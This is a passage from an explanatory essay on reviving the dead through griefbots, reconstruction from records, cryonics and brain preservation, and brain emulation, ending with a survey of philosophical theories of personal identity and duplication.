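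Conversation gives programs more room to imitate someone's style. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built imitations of 12 people and had 114 of their acquaintances chat for three minutes with either the real person or a program. The best program was a small model trained on the person's own messages and given a searchable memory of past events. Acquaintances took it for the real person in 44 percent of chats. They recognised the real person in only 71 percent of the chats with real people, so a short text chat is not a demanding test.

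### Griefbots and the people who use them

People judge griefbots more forgivingly because they want them to succeed. For *Designing Conversations with the Dead*, Manning, Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked 16 bereaved people to briefly describe someone they had lost. An operator then used GPT-4 to chat with each participant, either as the dead person or about that person. The participants cared more about whether the tone felt right than whether the facts were correct. One was struck by the line "Are you taking care of your heart, not just everyone else's?" and wondered where it came from. Since GPT-4 had only a short description, the line most likely came from its general knowledge of how caring relatives talk. Another participant stopped believing in the bot after one greeting his stepfather would never have used, even though the bot had his stepfather's background right.

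People who keep using a griefbot help to make it convincing. Li and Lan (*Remember You*, 2026) interviewed 26 people in China who had used one for at least a month. One woman corrected her father's bot by saying, "Dad, you never used to talk to me this way." Corrections like this add real information, at least about the father she remembers. But users also left out family secrets and let the dead person's faults fade. When a bot of one man's uncle forgot things, the man put it down to his uncle's age.

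Turchin and Chernyakov would call this immortality-for-others, meaning a revival that satisfies the people left behind. It is much easier than immortality-for-self, which has to satisfy the person who died. It can even get easier with time, because the bot doesn't have to match anything the relatives have forgotten. But their forgetting makes a true reconstruction harder, and griefbots could add to the problem. Li and Lan found that users' memories of talking to the bot began to blur with their real memories of the dead, so a later reconstruction of a father from his daughter's memories might partly reproduce the bot.

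### Why the right answers aren't enough

A program can correctly predict a person's answer without using that person's memories. Park and colleagues describe a participant who mentioned being enrolled in school, from which the model could infer that the participant probably had no supervisor at work, since full-time students are unlikely to have jobs. When the researchers removed 80 percent of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4 to 67.1 percent. A few facts about a person's situation can predict many of their opinions, but they don't recover the experiences described in the 96 minutes that were removed.

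Even perfect answers would be consistent with several different minds. Suppose that the woman of 1900 wrote to her mother that her marriage was happy. A happy wife would have written that, and so would an unhappy one who didn't want her mother to worry. A program could reproduce the letter without showing which she was, though the difference would have affected every day of her life. Turchin treats the mind as an unknown function and notes that recovering a function from its inputs and outputs is so hard in general that most cryptography depends on that difficulty.

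Behaviour might still be able to reveal a mind. If an operator had a good enough model of human brains and could watch the woman in enough different situations, few candidates might fit everything she did. But she is dead, so the operator can't observe her in new situations and has only the surviving records.

### What the past no longer shows

More computing power doesn't solve this, because physical processes destroy or hide much of the evidence. One difficulty is chaos, which affects a simulated history as much as a simulated brain. If the uncertainty in a simulation doubled every year, it would be about a billion times larger after 30 years. To offset each doubling, the operator needs one more bit of precision, either in the starting data or from a later record. Weather forecasts become useless after a few weeks, so a simulation that starts in 1850 can't reliably reproduce the weather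 on a particular afternoon in 1870 unless somebody recorded it. If simulated rain keeps the woman indoors on the day she should meet her husband, her simulated life will differ from her real one.

Decay removes the records that could correct such errors. Archaeologists can recover some of what seems lost. Turchin and Chernyakov point out that the chemistry of a hair sample reveals what a person ate, and they hope that future scientists will find subtler traces, perhaps in the positions of atoms inside solid objects. But a trace can help establish a fact only if that fact affected it, so a hair sample that may show someone ate fish is unlikely to show whether she enjoyed it.

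Turchin and Chernyakov claim that the universe never loses information, which also leads them to the idea of computing the past backwards. Suppose someone burned a letter. In principle, its text still affects the motion of the smoke, the ash and the light from the fire. To recover the text, an operator would have to track all of these with extraordinary precision, including the light that escaped into space. If the letter burned in 1900, that light is now about 126 light-years away, and no probe can catch up with it because nothing travels faster than light.

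A telescope far enough away could capture light that left Earth in 1900, but a civilisation that started from Earth would have to travel faster than light to get ahead of it. Turchin and Chernyakov suggest that black holes might serve as mirrors, since some light bends around them and comes back. A black hole 500 light-years away would return a minute part of the light of 1900 in the year 2900. Even a perfect image would show rooftops, streets and perhaps people walking, but not what they were thinking.

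"Quantum archaeology" is the hope that quantum mechanics offers a way around these limits. Some supporters start from retrocausal interpretations, in which quantum particles influence one another backwards in time. Turchin and Chernyakov concede that present quantum theory doesn't allow anyone to send a meaningful message this way, since the matching results it allows between distant particles are random. They still hope for help from experiments like the "bomb test", which can sometimes detect a light-sensitive bomb without setting it off. But the bomb has to be in the apparatus at the time, so the test gives no access to an object that no longer exists.

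### Making everybody instead

If the evidence isn't enough to identify the right candidate, an operator could try to create all of them. In the 40-bit example, a machine that ran all 1,024 candidates would be certain to run the woman, although nobody would know which one she was. Tipler's plan, the Omega Point theory, applies this to the whole of humanity. He supposed that the universe would stop expanding and collapse in a Big Crunch. A civilisation near the end could draw energy from the collapse and compute faster and faster, so that an unlimited number of steps would fit into the limited time left. The plan would need a great many steps, since the number of possible humans has an upper limit, cited by Turchin and Chernyakov, whose exponent alone has about seventy digits.

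Four years after Tipler's book came out, astronomers studying distant exploding stars found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. If this continues, there will be no Big Crunch and no unlimited supply of energy. Distant galaxies will also pass out of reach, leaving any civilisation with a finite amount of matter to build computers from. Nobody knows what drives the acceleration, so a later reversal remains possible, but current evidence is against the Big Crunch that Tipler's plan requires.

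Almond's quantum generator avoids the energy problem by running only one mind in each branch, but most of those minds would be wrong. In the 40-bit example, fixing 30 bits leaves 1,024 candidates. Only 11 of them have at most one mistake, while 252 have exactly five. With millions of open bits, almost every branch would contain a heavily altered version of the woman.

Some alterations would be harmless, such as remembering a green dress as blue, but others would damage the reconstructed person. Turchin quotes an online commenter, MakoYass, who points out that memories and character grow out of a life and so can't vary independently. A generator that picks them separately could produce a pianist who never had a lesson, or a woman who grieves for a child she doesn't remember having.

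Turchin proposes several fixes. The generator could start from a model in which any random setting gives a more or less healthy human mind, so that Bob would at least meet a person, though perhaps the wrong one. It could also keep everything the records establish and randomise only the rest. To address MakoYass's objection, Turchin would randomise events in a simulated life instead of features of the finished mind. If nobody knows whether the woman learned the piano, a random event decides whether she has lessons as a child, and her later memories and skills follow from that.

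With these repairs, the damaged minds become mostly healthy, but they are still strangers. Turchin's answer is that each may be someone who died in another universe. Suppose there are 1,024 universes, identical except that a different one of the 1,024 candidates lived and died in each. If an operator in every universe fills in the ten open facts at random, each candidate comes back once on average, though usually in the wrong universe. Philosophers would say that each candidate's measure, or share of all the outcomes, has not fallen. This requires the other universes to exist and their operators to take part without any contact. An operator who doubts either can count on only a one in 1,024 chance of having revived the woman.

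Turchin doesn't rely on the generator either. He warns that the quantum theory behind it may be false and that no future AI may want to build one, so he advises people to keep collecting data about themselves and to help preserve museums and archives. With Chernyakov, he recommends constant audio and video recording, psychological tests, written memories and notes on dreams. These could easily fill tens of terabytes, though most of the data would describe surroundings such as walls and furniture. The woman of 1900 can no longer record herself in this way.

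## How much of a person do cryonics and brain preservation keep?

A well-preserved brain would still contain the cells that held the person's memories, so an operator would not have to guess those memories from her letters. But dying, cooling and a century in storage might have damaged the cells. No one has revived a human being from cryopreservation. The evidence so far comes from microscope images of preserved brains and from small pieces of tissue that researchers have cooled and rewarmed.

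### From the deathbed to liquid nitrogen

Stephen Coles, a UCLA professor who studied ageing, died of pancreatic cancer in December 2014. He had entered a hospice in Scottsdale, Arizona, to be near the cryonics organisation Alcor. *A Controversial Cryonics Procedure Could Finally Make Immortality Possible* (tuzarapost, 2026) describes what happened after his death.

Alcor's team had to wait until Coles was legally dead. They then used a mechanical CPR device to restart his breathing and circulation and get oxygen to his brain. They injected anticoagulants to keep the blood flowing, cooled him in ice water, and replaced his blood with a solution for preserving organs. At Alcor, surgeons removed his head and pumped cryoprotectant, a medical antifreeze, through its blood vessels. A pathologist then took out the brain. Coles had died at about ten in the morning, and by dinnertime his brain was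 in an insulated tank at −140 °C. Cryonics organisations usually use a lower temperature, −196 °C, which is the temperature of liquid nitrogen.

The cryoprotectant is there to prevent ice. When water freezes, its molecules line up into crystals, which push cells apart and tear the connections between them. If enough of the water is replaced with cryoprotectant and the tissue cools fast enough, the molecules stop moving before they can line up, and the liquid sets as a glass, a process called vitrification. Chemical reactions practically stop in the glass, so a brain that reaches this state in good condition should stay that way as long as it stays cold.

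### Delay, shrinkage, ice and cracks

Coles died near his team, which gave them a good chance of preserving his brain well. Without blood flow, a brain uses up its energy within minutes, and its small blood vessels soon stop letting fluid through. Cryoprotectant that arrives later may miss whole regions. The founder of Nectome, an American brain-preservation company, describes such a case in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*. She began pumping preservatives into a 46-year-old man's body about 90 minutes after he died. She calls the result the best-preserved whole human brain she has seen, but some regions received no fluid. The neuroscientist Ken Hayworth looked at images from a region that did receive fluid and thought nobody could trace its connections by following each nerve fibre from a synapse back to its cell.

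Cryoprotectant itself causes damage. It is toxic at high concentrations, and it draws water out of the brain faster than the cryoprotectant can enter. According to the blog post *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a successful treatment reduces the brain's weight by half or more, and cryonicists regard the shrinkage as a good sign because it shows that the cryoprotectant reached the brain.

Greg Fahy and colleagues studied this shrinkage in *Ultrastructural and Histological Cryopreservation of Mammalian Brains by Vitrification* (2026). They vitrified whole rabbit brains and found no visible ice damage, but the tissue was so compressed that they could not make out its finer anatomy. When they washed out some of the cryoprotectant before taking images, the brains expanded and the details reappeared, but washing out more caused some neurons to burst.

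They also examined samples from the brain of a 73-year-old cancer patient. He had been short of oxygen for two days before he died, and his brain was kept cold for three hours before it received the cryoprotectant. Under the electron microscope, his cells and synapses looked mostly intact but compressed. Cells in partly rehydrated samples regained their normal shapes, but the team viewed those samples only under a light microscope, which can't show whether the connections survived. *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, written by a supporter of brain preservation, points out that the compression could be hiding broken membranes.

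Ice and cracks are the other dangers. A large piece of glass that cools unevenly comes under stress and can break. *Higher glass transition temperatures* reports that the stress depends strongly on the temperature at which the solution turns to glass, so better solutions might reduce cracking. In *Decompacting Identity*, mdarwin writes that some animals treated with an older cryonics method fractured so badly that nobody could pump fixative through them. He adds that large amounts of ice still form in today's patients when too little cryoprotectant reaches the tissue.

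A crack in the brain might not erase much information, because a future surgeon could match the broken surfaces, as an archaeologist does with a pot. Damage from decay and ice is harder to undo if different original structures would leave the same debris. In that case, the patient may have reached information-theoretic death even though most of the atoms are still in the tank.

### Fixing the brain first

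Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation avoids much of this damage. Technicians first pump glutaraldehyde, a fixative, through the blood vessels. It bonds proteins to one another and locks the cells in place within minutes. Because the tissue can no longer decay, they can add the cryoprotectant over several hours, slowly enough to avoid the shrinkage, and then vitrify the brain.

Glutaraldehyde is poisonous, and a fixed brain can't simply be warmed up and restarted. Supporters of the method instead expect a future machine to scan the brain and run the result as an emulation. A fixed patient therefore depends on functionalism being true in a way that an ordinary cryonics patient does not. If Searle is right, a scan would not help the fixed patient, who could come back only if someone learned to undo the fixation or rebuild the brain in living tissue.

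Hayworth set up the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010 and offered prizes to anyone who could preserve a mammal's whole brain with its connections traceable, in a form likely to last a century. A team at the company 21st Century Medicine, led by Nectome's future founder, won the small prize in 2016 with a rabbit's brain. Two years later it won the large prize with a pig's brain. The large prize was worth $80,000, according to MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is 100 percent fatal*.

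Hayworth watched the work from dawn to dark for three days and put tamper-proof seals on the samples whenever he left them. He then cut and imaged them himself, in three dimensions, at a resolution of 8 to 16 nanometres (a synapse is about 100 nanometres wide). He and the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung traced neurons through samples from randomly chosen parts of each brain. The test was demanding, but the foundation was not entirely independent. Its page *21st Century Medicine's Aldehyde-Stabilized Cryopreservation* acknowledges that it had helped to fund the experiments.

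Both animals were alive, under anaesthetic, when the procedure began. No country's law allows this on a dying person, so Nectome spent years adapting the method for use after death. Its team then used pigs to test how long after death they could wait before starting. They have to begin washing out the blood within about 14 minutes of the heart stopping, according to the abstract reproduced in Lifeboat Foundation's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*. After a delay of closer to 18 minutes, the brains showed clear cell breakdown, according to Hoodline's *Portland brain freezing startup plots leap from pig to people* (2026).

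This window is too short to wait for a natural death and then send for a team. Nectome therefore plans to work with terminally ill people in Oregon who choose a doctor-assisted death, so that its surgeons can be in the room when the heart stops. In May 2026 Hoodline reported that the company would invite its first volunteers within months. Fortune's *MIT ends contract with Nectome, the 100% fatal brain freeze startup* (2018) reported that Nectome was already taking deposits and that MIT had ended a contract with it after press coverage of its marketing. Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, was one of the depositors.

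Brain banks, which store brains for research, may offer a slower alternative. *Aldehyde-based cryopreservation of whole brains* describes soaking fixed human brains in gradually stronger cryoprotectant instead of pumping it through the vessels. The cryoprotectant takes about ten months to spread through a whole brain, and tissue frozen too early showed signs of ice. Soaking gets cryoprotectant into a brain whose vessels are blocked, but it can't restore anything that decayed before the fixative arrived.

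### Can a vitrified brain work again?

Researchers who leave out the fixative can test whether the tissue still functions. German, Akdaş and colleagues did this with mouse tissue in *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification* (2026). They cut slices a third of a millimetre thick from the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. They then vitrified the slices for up to a week and rewarmed them.

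The cells again used oxygen, fired and passed signals to one another. The slices also showed long-term potentiation, a lasting strengthening of synapses after intense stimulation, which neuroscientists think underlies learning. At one well-studied type of synapse, the response rose to 138 percent of its starting level, compared with 158 percent in fresh slices. With only seven or eight slices in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

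Whole brains were much harder than slices. The team vitrified them inside the skull, rewarmed them and then cut slices for testing. Only one attempt in three gave usable tissue, and the researchers measured activity only in the successes, so they warn that their results may show the best case. They never tried to wake a mouse. They also say their findings have limited implications for cryonics, because their healthy mice did not go through anything like a patient's last days. Nobody could cool a human brain as fast as the slices, which cooled at about 130 °C per second, because heat from its centre has to escape through the tissue around it.

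A synapse that can still strengthen shows that the tissue could form a new memory, but not that an old one survived. In the closest thing to a test of whether old memories survive, researchers trained the nematode worm *C. elegans*, cryopreserved it, and found that it still showed the learned behaviour after revival. The review *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, co-written by a researcher who ran the experiment, notes that no independent group has repeated it and that the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a person.

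### What neuroscientists expect

Michael Hendricks, a neurobiologist at McGill University, said in Observer's *The Executive Who Sells Cryonics to the Ultra-Wealthy Chasing Immortality* (2026) that he could count on one hand the neuroscientists who take the idea seriously. He accused Alcor of selling rich people "techno-sounding magic beans".

*What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) surveyed 312 neuroscientists, including 33 specialists in how the brain stores memories. About 70 percent agreed that long-term memories lie mainly in the connections between neurons and the strengths of those connections. They were more divided on whether anyone could read a memory from a complete snapshot of a brain, down to its molecules. About 46 percent thought this possible in principle, and 32 percent did not.

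The researchers then asked for probabilities, and told participants to assume that aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation had gone perfectly.

| What could someone do with the preserved brain, in theory? | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Decode at least some long-term memories | 41% |
| Build an emulation that behaves as if it has the original's memories, using only general knowledge of the species' cells | 40% |
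| Build the same emulation, with recordings of that brain's cells from when it was alive | 62% |

The median answer was 41 percent, but many participants were either very doubtful or fairly confident, with answers clustering around 10 percent and 75 percent. The median was 30 percent among memory specialists and 50 percent among the others, but there were too few specialists to be sure of the difference.

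Only 12 percent of the specialists and 7 percent of the others the researchers contacted responded. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which should have limited how many cryonics enthusiasts took part. Kendziorra also runs Tomorrow Bio, a company that sells cryopreservation, so it would help if someone without a stake repeated the survey.

Hendricks may still be right about Alcor. The survey was about a perfectly fixed brain, but most cryonics patients have unfixed brains that went without blood for a while before preservation. Someone could put the odds at 75 percent for the fixed brain and close to zero for the unfixed ones.

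### Reading a preserved brain

To emulate Coles, an operator would need to image his whole brain, trace every fibre in the images, and work out how each cell and synapse behaved. At the 8-nanometre resolution Hayworth used, a cubic millimetre of brain contains about two million billion points. A whole human brain is more than a million times that volume. At one byte per point, the images would fill over two billion one-terabyte drives.

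Tracing is also slow. Zanichelli and colleagues reported that people have fully checked less than 1 percent of the cells in the one cubic millimetre of human brain mapped so far. Better software will speed this up, and no known physical law rules out scanning the rest. But a human brain has nearly 700,000 times as many neurons as Eon Systems' virtual fruit fly.

Critics of brain preservation say that even a complete map of the brain's wiring would not be enough, because the same wiring can do different things. Suppose a neuron receives three inputs and fires when their total strength reaches 3. If each input has a strength of 1, the neuron fires only when all three are active. If each has a strength of 3, any one of them makes it fire. A diagram that records only the three synapses would be the same in both cases.

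Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans in 1986, but when Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed neuroscientists, the median predicted date for a worm emulation was about 2045. For a human emulation, the median was 2125, and participants gave a 10 percent chance of one by about 2075.

Supporters have two replies. The first is that memory can't depend on continuous brain activity. The review *Structural brain preservation* cites patients whom surgeons cool until their brains' electrical activity stops, and avalanche survivors whose hearts stopped in the cold. Many of these people wake up with their memories and personalities largely intact, so the information must have been stored in something that persisted without that activity.

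This is a good answer to the claim that a person vanishes when brain activity stops. But those patients' brains restarted themselves, with all their molecules in working order, and nobody had to know which molecules mattered. A scanner would have to record the right ones, and it could easily miss them. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues mention that in the cold, the tiny spines on which many synapses sit can disappear from hippocampal neurons, then grow back in the same places when the tissue warms. Something in the cell apparently preserves their positions, but a map made while the spines were missing would leave them out.

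The other reply is that a fixed brain contains much more than its wiring. The fixative should also hold most proteins in place, including the receptors that help set a synapse's strength. An operator who could identify these receptors might be able to tell a synapse of strength 1 from one of strength 3. Images like Hayworth's don't resolve individual proteins, so the scan would also need a way to label and locate molecules across the whole brain.

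Recordings from the living brain would help too, which is presumably why the third estimate in the survey was higher. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse brain, together with the activity of tens of thousands of its neurons, recorded while the mouse watched videos. Projects like this could show how well structure predicts activity. If it predicts activity well, future operators could apply the rules linking the two to people who died without any recordings.

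### Who keeps the tanks full?

The Turkish newspaper Sözcü, in *Gelecekte uyanma umuduyla insanları dondurdular*, reported 566 frozen people in the United States and 109 in Russia, with China third. In March 2026 Observer reported that Alcor held 250 frozen people and had about 1,600 living members. Alcor charges roughly $220,000 for a whole body and $80,000 for a head, plus membership fees starting at around $100 a month. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan charges $28,000 to $45,000, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*. Many members pay through life insurance, so someone who lets a policy lapse may lose their place.

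The tanks use no electricity, but the liquid nitrogen slowly boils away and somebody has to top it up. In the 1970s the Cryonics Society of California ran out of money to do this, and nine bodies thawed and decomposed in its vault at a cemetery in Chatsworth, Los Angeles. Relatives sued and won. James Bedford, frozen in 1967, is the only person from those first years still in storage. His family looked after his body until it was moved to Alcor in the 1980s.

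Alcor has operated since 1972, but it may need to last much longer. An organisation with a 1 percent chance of failing each year has about a 37 percent chance of surviving until 2125, the survey's median date for a human emulation. If the yearly risk is 0.1 percent, the chance rises to about 91 percent. Patients' chances would also improve if the superintelligent AI that Turchin and Chernyakov hope for arrived sooner. A failing organisation could also transfer its patients to another one, if the other had room and someone paid.

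Alcor took in about $4 million in 2024. About 40 percent came from fees and the rest from donations and investments, according to Observer. Its chief executive, James Arrowood, calls revival "the lottery ticket" and says his goal before he dies is better storage for donated organs. That work may keep the organisation useful and solvent, but its patients need later managers to keep caring about revival.

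Fixed brains should last longer than unfixed ones if the money runs out and cooling stops. Nectome's founder tested this on a rat in front of Andrew Critch, co-founder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. She waited five minutes after its heart stopped, preserved the brain, and kept one half at −32 °C overnight and the other in an oven at 60 °C. She estimated that the oven aged the tissue as much as at least a week at room temperature would. Critch picked slices at random, sent them to an independent laboratory for imaging, and consulted several neuroscientists. He judged both halves traceable and in nearly identical condition, and recommended a $550,000 investment in the company. The test covered only one rat for one night, but an unfixed brain would have rotted in the oven. A fixed patient's brain might therefore stay intact through a few missed deliveries of coolant, which would give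 relatives time to find another tank.

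## Would the revived person be the one who died?

Suppose a man called Martin dies in 2020 and technicians keep his brain in near-perfect condition. In 2200 an operator slices up the brain to scan it and starts two equally good emulations from the scan, on computers in Oslo and Lima. Both emulations remember Martin's wedding and his last night in hospital, say they are Martin, and want to know what happened to his wife.

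Either emulation might be very similar to Martin without being Martin. Turchin and Chernyakov call the similarity between two minds "informational identity" and being the same individual "observer identity". Similarity comes in degrees, and a good enough test could measure it, but observer identity seems to be all or nothing, and they admit that nobody knows how to measure it.

Even perfect similarity isn't obviously enough. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. If somebody kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is still dead, however alike they were. The philosopher Alex Byrne raises the same doubt about a teleporter that scans your body, vaporises it and builds an exact match on Mars. The person who steps out seems to remember stepping in, but may be only your replica. Martin's revival is similar, except that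 it takes 180 years and produces software instead of a body.

### What has to survive?

On the brain-continuity view, a person survives as long as his brain or living body does. If doctors repaired Martin's preserved brain, he would wake as if from a long coma, but if they sliced it up to make an emulation, the emulation would be somebody else. However, brain continuity doesn't guarantee that memories survive. Turchin and Chernyakov imagine extracting a piece of tissue from a dying brain, keeping it alive and growing a new brain from it. The new brain would be continuous with Martin's but would have almost none of his memories, so he would have little reason to look forward to this kind of revival.

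Psychological continuity means overlapping chains of memory, character and intention. Martin at seventy may remember nothing about being five, but he remembers being forty, and at forty he remembered being twenty, and so on. The philosopher Eric Olson explains that the later mental states must both resemble the earlier ones and be caused by them. An emulation made from a scan of Martin's brain meets both conditions, because its mental states resemble his and result from them through the scan.

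Other people think Martin is wherever his soul is. Closest-continuer theorists think he is the later person who best continues him, if the match is close enough. Defenders of branching identity think he can continue as several people at once.

| Account | Repaired brain | One emulation from a scan | One reconstruction from traces | Two equal emulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain continuity | Martin | Someone else | Someone else | Neither is Martin |
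| Psychological continuity | Martin | Martin | Martin, if enough of his mind shaped the result | Disputed |
| Soul | Martin, if his soul returns | Martin, if his soul enters it | Martin, if his soul enters it | At most one is Martin |
| Closest continuer | Martin | Martin | Martin, if the match is close enough | Neither, because they tie |
| Branching identity | Martin | Martin | Martin, if enough of his psychology carries over | Both are Martin |

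Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 34 percent favoured a psychological view of personal identity and 17 percent a biological one. When asked about a teleporter that rebuilds the traveller from new matter, 38 percent leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death. Supporters of the psychological view chose survival over death by 67 to 22 percent, while supporters of the biological view chose death by 70 to 12. The survey is old and didn't ask about uploading, but it suggests that people's judgements about survival depend heavily on the theory they start from.

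### The duplication argument

A lecture handout from the University of Notre Dame splits the memory theory of identity into two claims. One is that you can't be a past person unless memory links you to him. The other is that such a link guarantees you are him. Anyone who hopes to revive Martin as an emulation needs something like the guarantee, and the emulations in Oslo and Lima put it under strain:

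1. The man in Oslo and the man in Lima are two people, since one can sleep while the other is awake.
2. If both were Martin, they would be the same person as each other.
3. So they are not both Martin.
4. They continue him equally well, so nothing could make one of them Martin and not the other.
5. So neither is Martin.
6. Whether the man in Oslo is Martin can't depend on whether somebody switches on a computer in Lima.
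7. So the man in Oslo would not be Martin even if he were the only emulation.

Chalmers describes an upload in which the original survives. A harmless scan of Dave leaves two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave in the computer. Most people would let BioDave keep Dave's house and friends, because they think only BioDave is Dave. But if DigiDave isn't Dave while BioDave is alive, it is hard to see how killing BioDave could make DigiDave Dave.

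Closest-continuer theorists answer that whether an emulation is Martin can depend on whether a rival exists. Suppose the operator starts the Oslo emulation on Monday and the Lima one on Friday. From Monday to Thursday, the man in Oslo is Martin. On Friday the two emulations tie as Martin's closest continuer, so the man in Oslo stops being Martin. Oddly, Martin would then die a second time although nothing had changed inside the Oslo computer.

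Duplication is also a problem for the view that survival depends on brain continuity, though dividing a brain is far harder than copying a file. People can survive the loss of a whole brain hemisphere. Zimmerman (1999), in *The Compatibility of Materialism and Survival*, imagines a surgeon putting each half of a perfectly symmetrical brain into a different body. Both patients wake up with an equal claim to be the original person. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen, who thinks that people are living organisms, replies that neither would be. Zimmerman argues that van Inwagen must then also let a person's survival depend on whether someone else has a rival claim to be that person.

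A believer in souls can say that Martin's soul went to Oslo, to Lima or to neither, but nobody could find out which. Some philosophers instead treat a person as a series of stages spread over time. On this view, there were always two Martins, who shared every stage up to 2020. Zimmerman compares this to two roads that share a stretch of pavement. The view is consistent, but it means that the number of Martins in 2019 depends on what an operator does in 2200.

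### Does it matter who is identical to whom?

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit accepted that neither half-brain patient would be the original person, but denied that this would be as bad as dying. The original person would survive if only one half did, so it would be strange if saving the other half too killed him. Parfit concluded that what matters is psychological continuity and connectedness, which he called relation R, rather than identity. One person can have relation R to two successors.

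If Parfit is right, Martin can look forward to 2200 almost as he would look forward to waking up tomorrow. He may still ask on his deathbed whether he will open his eyes in Oslo or in Lima. Parfit answers that once Martin knows both men will remember asking this, there is no further fact to worry about. Many people find that impossible to believe because they feel the question must have an answer. The view also leaves practical disputes open. Chalmers notes that it is awkward to say whether both successors have the same rights. For example, both men can bear relation R to Martin, but they cannot each inherit the whole of his house.

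Defenders of branching identity go further and say that Martin's consciousness itself divides. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, objects to theories that contradict people's first-person points of view, or that give different identities to people with essentially the same point of view. An article from Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, applies this objection to someone who stays awake while a machine copies his brain. It rejects the common assumption that his stream of consciousness stays in his skull while an unrelated one begins in the computer.

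This treats the men in Oslo and Lima fairly, but what each man feels can't settle who he is, because a replica who wasn't Martin would feel equally sure that he was. If "both are Martin" doesn't mean that the two men are one person, the claim also seems to add nothing to Parfit's view except the idea of a dividing stream.

*Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* uses the distinction between types and tokens to explain branching. Two printed copies of a novel are two tokens of one type. If Martin is a type, he can be in Oslo and Lima at once, as the novel can be on two shelves. But while the novel survives the destruction of one copy, deleting the man in Lima ends a conscious life, and he would take little comfort in the type's survival in Oslo.

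### Replacing a brain slowly

Chalmers also gives an argument that a person could survive uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1 percent of a living man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. It is hard to believe that any single operation kills him. If he survives each one, he survives all 100, and by then his brain is entirely artificial. The surgeons could also do this over hours, minutes or seconds. If he survives that, it is hard to see why replacing the whole brain at once would kill him.

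Someone could reply that the intermediate stages preserve him. Sailors who replace a ship's planks one by one seem to keep the same ship, but if they build a matching ship from scratch, they have a new one. Chalmers thinks this is the best reply for people who doubt instant uploading, and that Parfit's view is the best reply to the duplication argument. He leans towards optimism about destructive scans but would hesitate before having one. He would happily upload gradually if he could.

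Nobody can upload Martin gradually without first getting his old brain working again. That might be possible for a patient preserved by cold alone, but if the technicians used glutaraldehyde, somebody would first have to undo the fixation. The best method for keeping the information in Martin's brain may therefore rule out gradual uploading, the kind Chalmers trusts most.

### Could a lucky match be Martin?

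Turchin thinks that if there are no souls, a good enough copy of a person probably is that person. The man in Oslo passes his test if he could compare his experience with the original's and find no difference. Turchin also defines a person's identity by his uncertainty about which of his copies he is. If the rooms in Oslo and Lima look the same, neither man can tell which city he is in, so by this definition they share an identity until one of them looks out of the window and learns where he is.

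But two things can be indistinguishable without being the same. A man with a perfectly implanted memory of climbing Everest can't tell that he never went. Turchin's test leaves out where the memories came from.

This matters most for reconstruction. If Almond's random generator happened to produce an exact match for Martin's brain, the match would pass Turchin's test, even though Martin had no influence on the result. But on the account of psychological continuity that Olson describes, it wouldn't be Martin, because its mental states would resemble his but wouldn't be caused by them.

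Most reconstructions would combine material that came from the dead person's mind with material that didn't. To recreate Martin's memory of his tenth birthday party, an operator might use a diary in which he described it, use a photograph his sister took, or guess correctly. All three methods could produce the same memory, but only the diary would carry forward one of Martin's own memories. The photograph also records his life, but the information in it never passed through his mind.

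Chalmers considers rebuilding Einstein from brain scans, genes, recordings, writings and other people's testimony. He suggests that anyone who accepts ordinary uploading could accept this too, and see it as being like Einstein waking from a long coma. That is reasonable where the records determine what Einstein's mind was like, because the reconstruction then still depends on facts about him, but less so where the machine has to guess.

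This problem is most serious for Turchin's hope that random generators in other universes would bring back our dead. No influence passes between the universes, so even a perfect copy would match the dead person only by coincidence. Parfit allowed many kinds of causal link between a person and their later self, but here there is no causal link between the dead person and the copy.

### The burned manuscript

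Philosophers of religion had much the same argument about resurrection by God. John Hick proposed that God could re-create a dead person by making a body with the same characteristics as the old one. Critics replied that this would be only a replica, and *Resurrection and the 'replica objection' (1983)* tries to strengthen Hick's defence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy includes the objection that if God could make one such body, he could presumably make two. Trusting God to make only one doesn't help, because on Hick's view the right arrangement of matter is enough, and a clever rogue angel might arrange it too, just as an operator with a backup file could make another copy.

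Van Inwagen imagined monks who claim to own a manuscript in Augustine's handwriting. They admit that it burned in 457, but say that God re-created it the next year. Van Inwagen thought that not even God could do this, because Augustine's hand would never have touched the new manuscript, even if it were a perfect duplicate. He argued that, for the same reason, a cremated man can't come back. The atoms of a living body are where they are because of the body's own processes, but the atoms of a re-created body would be there because God put them there.

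It wouldn't be enough for God to consult a plan of the old body, because, as Zimmerman explains, the chain of causes would then run through God's mind instead of staying within the body. A scan file is such a plan, so by this standard even a flawless emulation of Martin is a new thing. The obvious reply is that the text of Augustine's manuscript can survive the fire if somebody has copied it out. Much of the dispute about emulation is about whether a person is more like the manuscript or the text.

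Van Inwagen did believe in resurrection, and suggested that God might secretly take each dying person's body, or at least the brain, and leave a lifelike substitute to rot. Zimmerman finds this about as satisfying as the idea that God buried dinosaur bones to test our faith. *Resurrecting van Inwagen's simulacrum (2023)* defends van Inwagen's suggestion as a live option. Turchin and Chernyakov suggest a technological version in which time travellers swap dying people's brains for replicas. Cryonicists already keep the actual brain, which avoids the replica objection if a life can pause for 180 years and still be the same life.

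The philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker held that a revived person is the one who died if both have the same first-person perspective, roughly the ability to think of oneself as oneself. The men in Oslo and Lima each have such a perspective. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects, a perspective is Martin's because Martin has it. We would have to know which man was Martin before we could apply the test.

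### How many mistakes are too many?

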